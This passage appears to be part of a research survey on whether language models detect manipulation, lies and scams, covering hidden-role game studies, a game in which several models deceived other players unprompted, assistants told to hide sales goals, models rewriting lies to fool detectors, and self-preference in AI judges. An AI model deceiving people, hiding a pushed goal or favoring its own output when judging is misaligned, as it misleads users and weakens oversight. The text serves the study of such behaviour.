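The advantage of fine-tuned detectors depends on having thousands of labeled examples. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on different amounts of data in different parts of the study, which together give a rough learning curve for separating exploitative pushes from other pushes:

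| Replies used for training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 824 | 61% |
| About 1,200–1,500 | 69% |
| About 2,800–3,400 | 84% |
| About 4,700–5,000 | 89% |

After training on 824 examples, the fine-tuned detector was no better than GPT-5.4-mini given no examples. This may explain why the two kinds of detector performed about equally in *ChatbotManip*, where the training sets had only around 440 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only definitions of the tactics, had an average F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.61 for the best fine-tuned detector. On the simpler task of detecting any manipulation in a conversation, Gemini scored 0.91 and the fine-tuned detector 0.81. Going by the annotators' percentages, about two thirds of the conversations were manipulative, so flagging all of them would have scored roughly 0.80.

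A few examples in the prompt can sometimes replace training. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) tested whether detectors could tell if a chatbot had recommended a product on request, recommended one unasked, or recommended none. GPT-4 classified 65% of the conversations correctly with definitions alone and 86% with one example of each kind. A small trained detector classified 79% correctly. Apparently, GPT-4 could already do this task, and the examples clarified the boundaries between the researchers' categories.

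Fine-tuned detectors also have trouble with tactics they haven't seen. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector on three of the four vulnerabilities and tested it on the fourth. Its AUROC was 73%, compared with 84% for a detector trained on the same number of replies about all four. The assistants used a different tactic for each vulnerability, so what the detector learned from three of them was less useful for recognizing the fourth. For example, the assistants promised anxious customers relief, told customers short of money that the purchase was a saving or an investment, and presented themselves to lonely customers as someone to rely on.

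The detectors' performance dropped much less on new subjects and new models. Leaving a whole domain out of training lowered their scores by 0.2 points, and they did as well on closed models they had never seen as on the open ones. But this required varied training data. Srivastav and colleagues trained classifiers on each tactic in a single context, and when the context changed, F1 scores fell below 0.15 for several tactics.

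### Who is responsible for the push?

A regulator may also want to know whether a company ordered the assistant to push an option, since models sometimes do so on their own. Fine-tuned detectors identified this well when the company had stated its goal plainly, with an AUROC of 95% for open models. When the company had also told the assistant to hide the goal and write like a neutral adviser, the AUROC fell to 61% for open models and 53% for closed ones. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 44% and 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Two human annotators judged 50 of these replies and were correct on 56% and 66% of them. Exploitation itself was still as easy to detect as before, at about 90%.

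A detector trained on replies written with a hidden goal reached about 95%, so traces of the goal are still in the text. The detector also did well on two styles of concealment it hadn't seen, writing like a caring friend and giving only plain facts. However, it fell to 58% on goals stated plainly. It may have learned to recognize the effect of an order to hide something rather than the effect of a business goal. Training on a mixture of all four forms of instruction raised the score for hidden goals in closed models from 53% to 84% and lowered scores elsewhere by less than two points.

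### False alarms in other tests

Models that miss polite exploitation can still wrongly flag many other conversations as manipulative. The movie dialogues in *MentalManip* include 899 that all three annotators considered free of manipulation. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them, or 35%. Llama-2-13B flagged 879 and Llama-2-7B flagged 895, so these two models barely distinguished manipulative dialogues from the rest. The models tended to mistake profanity and general hostility for manipulation.

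A newer model, GPT-4o, had the same problem. Yang, Guo and colleagues reported in *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) that it caught 95% of the manipulative dialogues and that 74% of its flags were correct. More than two thirds of the dialogues are manipulative, so it also flagged about three quarters of the harmless ones. Asking it to reason step by step made it slightly less accurate, unless the prompt also included worked examples. In its written reasoning, GPT-4o treated conflict, vagueness and informal speech as signs of manipulation. A model that relies on these signs would flag a couple's argument and could easily miss a polite chatbot that uses a customer's poverty to sell a voucher.

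Some benchmarks don't test whether models also flag harmless responses as harmful. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025) contains 401 examples of manipulative or otherwise harmful chatbot responses, each with a safe alternative. Six models judged whether each harmful response was safe and what kind of harm it could cause. Their weighted detection scores ranged from 71.8 for Qwen-2.5-72B to 89.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they were least accurate on responses that undermine a person's autonomy (71%) and most accurate on physical harm (84%). The models never had to judge the safe alternatives, so the scores don't penalize a model for calling everything unsafe.

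In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much 13 models manipulate by giving them hidden goals in 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user. GPT-4o rated each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Four models had average total scores above 30 out of 150: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite its high general ability, which fits the restraint of the newer GPT models in the customer-service study.

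The exact scores should be read with some caution because the researchers told GPT-4o not to give zeros lightly and to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the assistant had planned it as a tactic. GPT-4o could check for such planning because it also read the assistant's private reasoning, which an outside checker would not normally see. Even with this access, its scores correlated at only 0.46 with those of human annotators on 1,680 conversations. The researchers had first put each person's scores on a common scale, so this figure can't show whether GPT-4o overestimated manipulation overall.

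## Do models catch lies and scams as well as they carry them out?

In party games such as Mafia and Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and the others try to work out who they are by talking. The hostile players know everyone's role and have to lie to stay in the game. These hidden-role games offer the most direct comparison between deceiving and detecting, because the same model can play on either side under the same rules, and researchers can score both sides by wins. Clicks on phishing emails and detection rates can't be compared this way.

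Much of this research uses a text version of the video game Among Us. Crewmates carry out tasks around a spaceship while one or more impostors secretly kill them. When a player finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win by killing enough crewmates or surviving until time runs out.

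### Rating liars and detectives

In *Hoodwinked* (2023), an early experiment with a similar game, more advanced models did better as killers than less advanced ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. Discussion made players who hadn't witnessed the murder 22 percentage points more likely to identify the killer.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, compared the two skills across 18 models and 2,054 games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. They gave every model one Elo rating as an impostor and another as a crewmate. Elo is the rating system used in chess. Everyone starts at 1500, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. An impostor with rating R_i who faces crewmates with an average rating of R_c has an expected chance of winning of

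E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 has a 64% chance of winning (E = 0.64) against crewmates who average 1500. A win raises its rating by 32 × 0.36, or about 11.5 points, while a loss lowers it by more, about 20.5 points, because a loss was less likely.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings as impostors than the other models. As crewmates, they were about as good as smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier models were getting better at deceiving but not at detecting deception.

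The two ratings are hard to compare directly because the rules may favor one role. If impostors won 64% of games between equally skilled players, their ratings would settle about 100 points above the crewmates' even if nobody was especially good at lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso allow for this by comparing each model with the average for each role.

That doesn't correct for the different sizes of the teams. Each game mixed several models, and a player's rating depends only on whether its team won. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and one model is 100 points better than the others at both lying and detecting. As one of two impostors, it makes its team 50 points stronger, but as one of five crewmates, it makes its team only 20 points stronger. Its impostor rating would be about 30 points further above average than its crewmate rating, although it is equally good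 in both roles. A weak model would look relatively better at detecting.

Team size could therefore produce at least part of the reported gap, but a smaller experiment suggests that part of it may be real. In 400 games between two models, Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and Phi-4, a much smaller model, did better as a crewmate. Team size can't easily explain why the better model depended on the role, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

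Curvo (2025) reported a more striking gap in *The Traitors*. Three traitors hid among seven "faithful" players, and each of three models played ten games.

| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful players' votes that were for a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |

In the first vote, a faithful player who picked someone at random would choose a traitor three times out of eight. GPT-4o's faithful players did much worse than that, so something was actively misleading them. Curvo suggests that skill at deception may grow faster than skill at detection. But all ten players in a game were the same model, so the faithful players who failed to vote out GPT-4o's traitors were also GPT-4o. The results could therefore come from skilled lying, poor detection or both. Finding out which would require putting GPT-4o's traitors among DeepSeek's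 faithful players, and DeepSeek's traitors among GPT-4o's.

### What a win measures

In the game Among Us, an impostor can win without deceiving anyone, by killing quickly, avoiding witnesses and letting the clock run out. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much this matters with 21 models and 8,718 games. Before and after each discussion, the players privately stated how likely each of the others was to be an impostor, which let Mirakhor measure deception and detection separately from winning.

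In the games that pitted different models against each other, models' ratings as crewmates correlated strongly (0.81) with the accuracy of their suspicions. Their ratings as impostors correlated at only 0.22 with how well they lowered suspicion of themselves, and at 0.47 with a measure that combines survival and kills. Two other rating systems gave similarly weak results for deception. With only 20 models, the true correlation behind the 0.22 could be anywhere from slightly negative to fairly strong, at about 0.6. Still, impostor ratings clearly reflect skill at deception much less well than crewmate ratings reflect skill at detection.

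When each model played against copies of itself, suspicion of the impostors rose during discussions for all 21 models, by between 0.5 and 17 percentage points on average. Mirakhor concludes that the impostors won without successfully deceiving anyone, which is too strong, because suspicion also rises when other players report what they saw. An impostor that keeps that rise small may be deceiving the others quite well. The impostors also had to choose from ready-made cover stories, so the games don't show how well they lie with stories of their own.

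The number of impostors had a large effect on who won. These are the averages for games between copies of the same model. The detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of the crewmates' suspicions. The last column shows the score a crewmate would get, while everyone is still alive, by giving every other player the same chance of being an impostor.

| Crewmates and impostors | Crew wins | Detection score | Score with equal suspicion |
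|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 94% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 5 and 1 | 92% | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 and 2 | 46% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 5 and 2 | 65% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

In games with four crewmates, adding a second impostor raised the impostors' share of wins from 6% to 54%, although the models were the same. Whether models appear better at lying or at detecting lies can therefore depend on the number of impostors.

Detection looks worse in the last column than in the raw scores. With two impostors, the crewmates' stated suspicions were on average no more accurate than suspecting everyone equally. Their main suspect may still have been an impostor fairly often, since the score also penalizes overconfidence.

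Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players, all of them Llama 3.2. Impostors won more often than crewmates, and their advantage grew with more impostors. The choice of model may partly explain this, since in Mirakhor's games a small version of Llama 3.2 was the only one of 21 models whose impostors usually beat crewmates of the same model.

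Llama's impostors rarely told outright lies. Most of their deceptive statements were vague or evasive, so a detector that only checked facts would have missed them. Deceiving more didn't reliably help the impostors win, and how much the players talked made little difference either. Crewmates did better when they agreed on someone to eject.

A model's success at deception games can depend more on what it can see than on how well it lies. In *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models that can process images played Among Us in a three-dimensional world. When the impostors could see only what was in front of them, rather than a map of the whole game, they didn't kill anyone in ten games. GPT-4.1-mini's win rate as an impostor fell from 40% to zero, although its ability to lie hadn't changed. In games between different models, good impostors also tended to be good crewmates, which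 suggests that general skill at the game matters in both roles. Winning impostors stood out most for how convincingly they behaved like ordinary crewmates.

### Scoring individual statements

Researchers don't need to rely on wins if they can score each lie and each accusation. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) tried this in *WOLF*, with 100 games of Werewolf that each had eight players, two of them werewolves. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no declared winner. The listeners' judgments were correct 52% of the time, and 71% to 73% of the statements they flagged were deceptive.

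These listeners could barely detect deception. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because speakers had labeled 69.4% of all statements as deceptive, so about 69% of the listeners' flags would have been correct even if they had flagged statements at random. If they had called every statement deceptive, they would have been right 69% of the time instead of 52%.

The labels are also strange. Villagers, who have little reason to lie, marked 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive, often because they had hedged or left something out. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how often werewolves deceived, 31% in one place and 56 of 74 statements in another. We can avoid relying on these labels by comparing how often listeners flagged each role's statements. They flagged about 60% of the werewolves' statements, 61% of the doctor's, 62% of the seer's and 50% of the ordinary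 villagers'. The doctor and seer are special players on the villagers' side who also have information to hide, so the listeners may have been reacting to secrecy.

Another way to separate lying from detecting lies is to have one model judge transcripts from different liars. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 Mafia games between copies of GPT-4o and 28 games between people. Each game had two mafia members. GPT-4-Turbo correctly named at least one of them in 52% of the model games and 59% of the human games, compared with 38% and 40% for random guesses. The researchers conclude that models deceive better than people.

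The evidence for this is weak. The detective judged each game several times, seeing the transcript up to a different day each time, so the percentages rest on only 63 separate games, and a difference of six or seven points could easily be chance. The transcripts also differ in much more than the quality of the lies. GPT-4o's games averaged about 30,000 words, and the human games about 430. The detective may have found the mafia harder to pick out because it had to read about 70 times as much text.

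Spotting a liar also doesn't always tell a player how to vote. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, a third role that also has an incentive to deceive, so a player who notices deception still has to decide whose deception to act on.

### When the warning is true

Most of these experiments assign some players to be liars, so they can't show whether models would choose to deceive. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) gave one model private information and let it decide how to use it. Four players, all different models, each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is a "death room". One player knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone does.

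A player gets 2 points for having a food room alone and 1 point for sharing it with one other player. Three or more players in the same food room get nothing, and a player who enters the death room loses a point. If the informed player warns everyone and the four spread out over the three food rooms, they average 1.5 points each. If someone else enters the death room, the remaining three can each take a food room alone and get 2 points. The informed player can therefore gain by deceiving someone, even though honesty is better for the group.

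Eight frontier models took turns as the informed player in 392 games. They behaved deceptively in 73% of the games without being told to. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to someone, while Grok usually kept silent or supported a plan that put someone there. Counting silence as deception raises the overall rate but hardly affects the result for the two Claude models, which lured other players in more than 80% of their games.

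The same models also challenged true warnings. In the 79 games where the informed player was honest, 237 uninformed players received a true warning. They often questioned whether it was true or asked how the informed player knew, and those who did entered the death room twice as often as those who didn't.

The uninformed players' doubt was sensible given the evidence they had, so not all of this should count as poor detection. They had no reason to think that anyone knew where the death room was, and someone who wanted a food room alone could easily invent a warning to keep others out. The higher death rate also doesn't prove that arguing led players to the wrong room, since players who already wanted that room had more reason to argue.

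A model can fail by distrusting honest people as well as by trusting liars, and most hidden-role games measure only the combined result of both mistakes. When Casey and colleagues told everyone that one player knew which room was dangerous, deception by that player largely disappeared in six of the eight models. Telling the informed player that the dangerous room was permanently fatal had a clear effect on only one model.

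### Truth bias

One explanation for truth bias, the tendency to presume honesty, is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014. It holds that people normally believe what they hear until something makes them suspicious. *AVCORP* (2026), a paper on defending models against deception, draws on this theory and argues that a detector should identify what the speaker wants it to believe, and why.

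Truth bias is useful when lies are rare. Suppose someone believes 90% of what they hear, whether or not it is true. If one statement in ten is a lie, they will be right about 82% of the time, because they believe 90% of the truths and reject 10% of the lies. If half are lies, they will be right only 50% of the time. Truth bias can therefore work well in ordinary conversation but fail badly in a game of Werewolf or an inbox that receives many scams.

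Some evidence suggests that language models have a truth bias too. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock that found a strong truth bias when models judged whether statements were true. AICET's tests of feedback on faulty programs also suggest such a bias.

But truth bias doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of models. The listeners in the Werewolf games flagged about half of what ordinary villagers said, and the players in Four Bridges often challenged true warnings. Instructions can also move a model from one extreme to the other, as they did when GPT-4o-mini screened email. Players in a game are told that someone may be lying, but a user who asks for a summary of a letter usually gives no such warning. Models are probably most trusting in everyday tasks where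 nobody has mentioned deception, so game results may overstate how suspicious they are in those tasks.

### Lies that pass as truth

Some lie detectors are small models trained on statements that researchers know, or have good reason to believe, are true or invented. Kleinberg and colleagues tested such detectors and human judges on 243 true stories about people's lives and 262 invented ones. They then had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite the invented stories to seem true.

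When the model rewrote stories to fool people, people did no better than chance at judging them, and the same was true of detectors when the stories were rewritten to fool detectors. Detectors were still right 63% to 78% of the time on stories rewritten to fool people. People also still did better than chance on stories rewritten to fool detectors when they judged how detailed a story was rather than whether it was true. So a rewrite that fooled one didn't necessarily fool the other.

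Several of the same researchers later compared people with Llama 3.3 in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026). Both tried to change a trained detector's verdict, with up to ten tries per statement. Some tried to make lies look true, and others tried to make true statements look like lies.

| Outcome | Llama 3.3 | People |
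|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as truth | 90.6% | 52.7% |
| Truths that passed as lies | 4.2% | 52.2% |

Llama was far better than people at the first task and almost incapable of the second. If it understood what makes a statement look false to this detector, it should have been able to do both. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people targeted signs of deception, while the model made general changes that happen to signal truth. A model can therefore be very good at getting lies accepted without knowing much about what distinguishes them from truths, so there is no reason to expect it to be equally good at catching them.

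The detector also failed partly because of its threshold. It recognized only 9% of Llama's rewritten lies but accepted 96% of its rewritten truths, because nearly everything Llama wrote looked truthful. Its AUROC on these texts was 77%, so it usually gave a truth a higher score than a lie, and a stricter threshold would have caught more of the lies. On the human versions its AUROC was only 59%, so people's rewriting made lies and truths harder for the detector to tell apart than Llama's did.

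The result applies only to one detector and to statements it had first classified correctly and with confidence. The researchers also chose Llama because it had been the most successful of three open models. They didn't test whether Llama's versions would fool people or another language model. They also didn't ask Llama to judge statements, so its success at fooling the detector can't be compared with its own ability to detect lies.

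### Scam conversations

In a scam, the target can ask questions, check claims and take time before answering. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 18,648 scam conversations in English and Chinese. In each conversation, one model played the scammer and one played the target, an ordinary person. Each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, played both roles and was paired with every model, including itself.

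The scam succeeded in 4.1% to 5.4% of the conversations, depending on the language. The target explicitly recognized it in 32.6% to 37.9%. Another 29.6% to 41.3% ended without a result, usually close to the limit of ten turns. The rest broke down early, mostly because a model's safety rules interfered.

These models appeared much better at resisting scams than at carrying them out, but a scam can fail without being detected. In roughly a third of the conversations, the target neither gave in nor said that it was dealing with a scammer, and a real scammer wouldn't have to stop after ten turns. The target also had no money to lose and no reason to be lonely, frightened or in a hurry. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading the success rates as estimates of how well scams would work in the real world.

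The researchers also left out OpenAI's GPT models because these refused to play the scammer from the first message. A refusal doesn't show how well a model could recognize a scam, so the comparison may be missing models that would have been good targets.

Unlike the other scam and phishing experiments, this one paired every model with every other model and with itself. The researchers compare the results by model, role and language. The same data would also allow a test for an own-output effect, by comparing scams by a model's own copies with scams by other models.

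Many people will ask a model for advice rather than have it answer the scammer for them. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in this advisory role. The models followed 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams and 60 legitimate. At up to five points in each conversation, the model could let it continue, recommend checking something, warn the user or stop the conversation. It also had to say what was wrong, if anything.

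No model explicitly told a user to do something unsafe, but the share of scams in which a model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%. If one counted only harmful advice, the models would all look equally safe. The standard for intervening was low, since a recommendation to check something counted as much as a warning.

Models that intervened sometimes gave the wrong reason. Each scam had one of four causes: the contact wasn't who they claimed to be, had no control over the property, hadn't provided enough proof, or sent the user to an unauthorized place to pay or submit documents. The stronger commercial models had particular trouble with contacts who had no control over the property. Such a contact may be a real person at a real company, with genuine photos of a real apartment. If a model warns only that the contact's identity looks doubtful, the user can confirm the identity and then send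 the deposit.

Other models had the opposite problem and identified the right cause but did nothing to protect the user. So a model can notice trouble without acting on it, even when it has been told to look for it. The test is also easier than a real scam in one respect, because its messages were fixed in advance and the scammer couldn't respond to a warning by offering new proof or a different way to pay.

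## Do models recognize and favor their own text?

A model might judge a scam email more leniently if it recognized the email as its own. *Self-recognition* is a model's ability to tell text it wrote from text by others. A model could also be lenient without recognizing the email, if it rates writing in its own style more highly. *Self-preference* means that a model rates its own text higher than the text's quality warrants, whatever the reason. Researchers have studied both mainly with harmless material, such as news summaries, stories and code.

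### What a model has to go on

Models don't remember what they wrote in earlier conversations. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of what models know about themselves, describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution". When a model reads an unsigned email it wrote earlier, it can look for habits of style it associates with itself, or it may react to how predictable the text is.

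Predictability has a standard measure. Language models write by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. *Perplexity* is how surprising a text is to a model, given those probabilities:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_t)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens.

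A model's own text tends to have low perplexity under that model, because the model generated it using the same probabilities that determine perplexity. Low perplexity is therefore evidence that the model wrote a text, but not proof, because another writer's text can have even lower perplexity. Suppose model A ends 60% of its emails with "Best" and 40% with "Regards", while model B always ends with "Best". On that one word, A's perplexity is 1.96 for its own emails and 1.67 for B's.

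In practice, the clue seems fairly good for large models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token before it sees it. Five models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was least uncertain when reading its own. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, where it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, equivalent to choosing among 10% to 33% fewer equally likely tokens.

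A model has more evidence about which text is its own when it wrote that text earlier in the same conversation. Tran (2026) found in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* that 13 of 25 open models represent their own messages differently from the rest of the conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can check whether words attributed to them match what they had been about to write. A new instance of the model that reads a pasted email can't make this check, because it has no earlier intentions to compare the email with.

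### Asking models which text is theirs

A difference inside a model helps it recognize its own text only if the model can use that difference when asked. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found little evidence that models can do this. They had ten models write 100 texts each, then asked every model about all 1,000. They ran the test once with texts of about 100 words and once with texts of about 500.

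The first question was whether the model had written the text. A model that always said no would be right 90% of the time, but the ten models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. The second question was which of the ten models had written it. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model for 94% of the short texts and 98% of the long ones, although GPT and Claude models had written only 40%. In their written reasoning, they often associated good writing with those families.

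Asking a model to pick a text's author from a list partly tests whether it can identify itself by name. GPT-5 once ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the mistaken grounds that it had not been released yet. Asking the model whether it wrote the text, yes or no, avoids this problem, but the results then depend on how readily the model answers yes. GPT-5 tended not to claim a text without certainty, while the Chinese model GLM claimed nearly half of the texts.

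Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, got a more positive result on an easier task. They had six models distinguish human text from model text. The models consistently did better when the model text was their own, though they did not do very well with either their own text or another model's. A model could have this advantage without recognizing the text as its own. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* found no consistent advantage of this kind, so the advantage may depend on the models and texts.

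In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) traced much of the disagreement between studies to how researchers ask models to identify their own text. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to sensitive questions, and code. The models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. They also did better when both texts were in the user's message than when the researchers presented them as the model's own earlier replies.

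The models' accuracy also depended on the strength of the model that had written the other text. St. Amand and colleagues compared strength using Elo ratings from a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger one. Models would produce this pattern if they claimed whichever text seemed better. When the researchers instead asked which of the two texts was better, the answers followed a very similar pattern.

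Some models do recognize their own text to some extent, beyond what quality explains. For pairs of texts in a user's message, the researchers estimated how accurately each model would pick out its own text if the other came from an equally strong model. The estimate was above 50% for 21 of 23 models and settings, and reliably so for 17. When a single text was presented as the model's own earlier reply, accuracy against an equally strong model was always within five points of guessing. A good score against weaker models is therefore poor evidence that a model recognizes its own text.

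In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model write a story, had a model change part of it, and asked the original writer to find the changed part. Across 36,000 stories, six models did better than chance, but their accuracy varied a lot depending on which model made the change. They did worse on longer stories and on changes near the beginning or end. However, a model may find a changed sentence because it clashes with the sentences around it, which another reader might also notice.

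### Recognizing machine writing in general

Newer models are much better at the easier task of telling whether any AI wrote a text. The blogger n8programs, in *AI Has an Eye for AI*, showed models 50 human passages and 50 AI versions of such passages. GPT-4 was right 52% of the time, GPT-4.1 71%, and the best GPT and Claude models of early 2026 more than 90%. Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, suggested the test and paid for the computing.

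A lack of examples seems to have limited older models more than a lack of ability. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 52% to 85% when the prompt included four labeled passages of each kind. Newer models have probably seen far more AI-written text in training. On harder passages, which another model had misjudged twice, GPT-5.5 was right 86.8% of the time without examples and 96.2% with eight of each kind.

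This ability doesn't help a model tell its own text from another model's. It may also fail when the text is deliberately disguised as human. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (Burger, Talley and Trotter, 2025) found that three models easily identified ordinary AI-written answers to computer science questions, but did much worse when the AI writing the answers was told to sound human. GPT-4 Turbo's success on the ordinary answers means little, because it also labeled 22 of 25 human texts as AI-written. Claude 4 Sonnet mislabeled 7 of the 25 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mislabeled 8.

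### A model that missed its own forgeries

ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes an apparent failure of self-recognition. Researchers used OpenAI's image model GPT-Image-2 to change totals, dates and transaction numbers in more than 3,000 receipts and forms. When they showed the model these forgeries, it classified nearly 85% of them as genuine, and more detailed instructions made it do worse.

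But people and specialized forensic tools also did badly. People were right 50.1% of the time, and two forensic tools scored 0.599 and 0.585, on what appears to be a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The edits replace a few characters and match the lighting and texture around them, so there may have been very little to see. In an earlier test, *AIForge-Doc* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o also performed close to chance on documents forged by other companies' models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and one from Ideogram.

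ChannelNews also doesn't report how often GPT-Image-2 called genuine documents fake. If that rate was also 15%, the model did no better than chance, but if it was zero, the few documents it flagged were all fake.

An experiment with pictures of faces seems to show the opposite. *Beyond Generation* (2026) reports that detection of Gemini's images reached 100% even after the researchers had removed every watermark, and concludes that Gemini can recognize its own artifacts. A high detection rate alone doesn't support this conclusion, because Gemini's faces may be easy for any model to spot. The best detector in the study was GPT-5.2. Both experiments would need to test every judge on images from every generator to tell whether a model is unusually good or bad at recognizing its own images, or whether those images are easy or hard for all models.

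### How researchers found self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, first linked self-recognition and self-preference experimentally. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of summaries of the same news article, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models tended to favor their own summaries, most strongly when the other was written by a person.

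The researchers could detect favoritism without knowing which summaries were better. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary over GPT-3.5's in 70% of comparisons. If GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, it would prefer its own in the other 30%, and the two figures would add up to 100%. In the experiment, the sum was above 100% for every pair of models, so at least one judge in each pair favored its own summaries.

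They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate and favored their own summaries more than before. Across many versions of the models, including some trained on unrelated tasks such as counting vowels, self-preference increased roughly linearly with self-recognition.

Panickssery and colleagues argued that recognition probably causes preference, but acknowledged that the correlation can't prove it. The training may also have taught the models to pick their own summary regardless of the question, because both questions used the same kind of pair and the same two possible answers. When St. Amand and colleagues trained three newer models to recognize their own text, the models also preferred it more often, by a median of 25 percentage points when comparing two texts but only 7 points when judging one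 alone.

These early judges were also unreliable because their choices often depended on the order of the summaries. When the two summaries were swapped, Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time and GPT-4 25% of the time. The researchers averaged over both orders to cancel this out, but a judge that responds mostly to order can show little preference for anything else.

### A better writer deserves higher marks

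If a judge prefers its own answers 70% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate these explanations with an independent reference judgment. Suppose the reference prefers the judge's answers 62% of the time. Then

self-preference = judge's rate − reference rate = 70% − 62% = 8 percentage points

Their experiments used a combined verdict from three models of other families as the reference. This verdict agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, so it only approximates quality.

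The correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the reference preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers by 2.2 percentage points. Without the correction, Qwen would appear to favor its own answers slightly, because Llama preferred them 50.0% of the time.

Percentage points are hard to compare between models of different ability, though. In the example, the bias multiplies the odds that the judge picks its own answer by 1.43, from 62:38 to 70:30. If the reference preferred the judge's answers 95% of the time, the same multiplication would raise the rate to only about 96.5%. The measured bias would be 1.5 points instead of 8, even though the judge favored itself just as much.

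Poor judges cause the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues measured a bias of 41.7 points for the tiny model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. But a judge that picks at random chooses its own answers half the time. If the reference almost never prefers those answers, the judge appears to have a bias of nearly 50 points even though it has no preference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, using other models' similarly bad answers as the control. On average, judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

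Some favoritism remained after this control. On a set of general instructions, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average 43.5% chance of winning, and 22.9 points remained after subtracting the chance it gave other models' inferior answers. On reading questions, however, the same subtraction reduced Qwen2.5-7B's figure from 30.0% to −6.5 points, so it favored other models' wrong answers over its own.

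*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers of nearly equal quality. Two strong models scored answers from 20 models to 100 questions, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They also left out judges that couldn't reliably pick the better answer when the difference was large. Among the remaining judges, the more capable ones were often no fairer, and sometimes more biased.

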